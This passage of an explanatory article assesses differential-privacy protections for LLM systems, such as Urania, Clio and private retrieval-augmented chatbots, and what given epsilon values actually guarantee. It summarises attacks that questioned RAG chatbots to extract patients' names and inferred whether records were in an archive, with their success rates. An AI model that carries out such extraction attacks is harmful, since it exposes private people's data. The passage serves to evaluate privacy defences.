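The formal guarantee at ε = 25 is nonetheless very weak. It allows an output to be e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as likely with Hugo's conversation as without it. An attacker who began with odds of one in a million that Hugo was in the data could end up with odds of 72,000 to 1 in favour. Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so if Hugo had two similar conversations in the study, ε for him would be 50.

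Annamalai and colleagues agree that both settings would probably be inadequate in the worst case, and say they chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor. They add that real deployments don't typically use such values, although Snowflake's default weekly limit of 233 is far looser. Peter Kairouz co-wrote both the attack paper and the Urania paper, so the comparison is not entirely independent, but the worst-case set-up made it harder for Urania to do well.

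### Does a large ε protect anyone?

Much of the experimental evidence is encouraging. Mori and colleagues asked their chatbots "Who is the patient diagnosed with…?" for each of the 100 diseases. Ordinary RAG revealed a patient's full name 81 to 90 times, while the two private systems did so at most twice on average. In membership tests on the voting method and MURAG at ε = 10, the attacker's AUC fell from 0.61–0.66 to about 0.5, the level of random guessing.

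*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports how leaks and usefulness changed with ε when an attacker repeatedly questioned a system holding an archive of Enron emails. Thirteen items leaked without protection. The voting method leaked none at ε values from 1 to 10 and two at ε = 20. The same test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real text better. Perplexity was 3.31 without an archive and 2.87 with an unprotected one. With the voting method, it was 42.17 at ε = 1, 4.22 at ε = 5 and 2.96 at ε = 10. All three of these settings leaked nothing, but only ε = 10 scored better than having no archive.

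These results show that the noise weakens the attacks researchers have tried. The guarantee doesn't ensure this protection, since at ε = 10 it would allow an AUC of 0.99995. Zhang points out that both membership tests compared documents in the archive with documents of a different kind, which can distort the score. The attacks were also weak, reaching an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66 against an unprotected system, while other researchers have reached 0.991.

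Clio's history is a reason not to rely on failed attacks as evidence that a system is safe. Liu and colleagues tested their simplified Clio with their own attack, which Annamalai and colleagues describe as mostly ineffective. CLIOPATRA, an attack published the next year, succeeded. Nobody has proved that a better attack on a system with ε = 10 exists, but the mathematics doesn't rule one out. Zhang found no justification in the papers for choosing this value based on how people would use the systems, and concludes that it reflects the point at which the methods become useful.

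A hospital that adopts one of these systems at ε = 10 should therefore treat it as a tested filter that works considerably better than instructing the model to keep records confidential. It shouldn't tell patients that they have a mathematical guarantee, because a guarantee this weak permits almost everything they would worry about.

Stronger guarantees are possible for broad trends. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their statistics, with δ at zero. At that level, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a conversation is in the data can become at most 51% sure. The study still produced about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design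 with Food Images and Pricing".

Random sampling makes such a small ε possible. If a study draws one conversation in a hundred and nobody knows which, Hugo's is probably not included, and an ε of about 1.6 within the sample amounts to 0.04 overall. When Wu and colleagues tried sampling for a chatbot, the chatbot did worse than the model without an archive. A question with 50 relevant documents would have only about five left after sampling one in ten. A study of trends can leave out most conversations because it doesn't need any particular one.

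Tucker-Ray and colleagues say the noise still made precise comparisons of wording between categories impossible, and they left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so for somebody with 25 conversations in the period, the bound rises to ε = 1. Further studies of the same conversations would raise it more.
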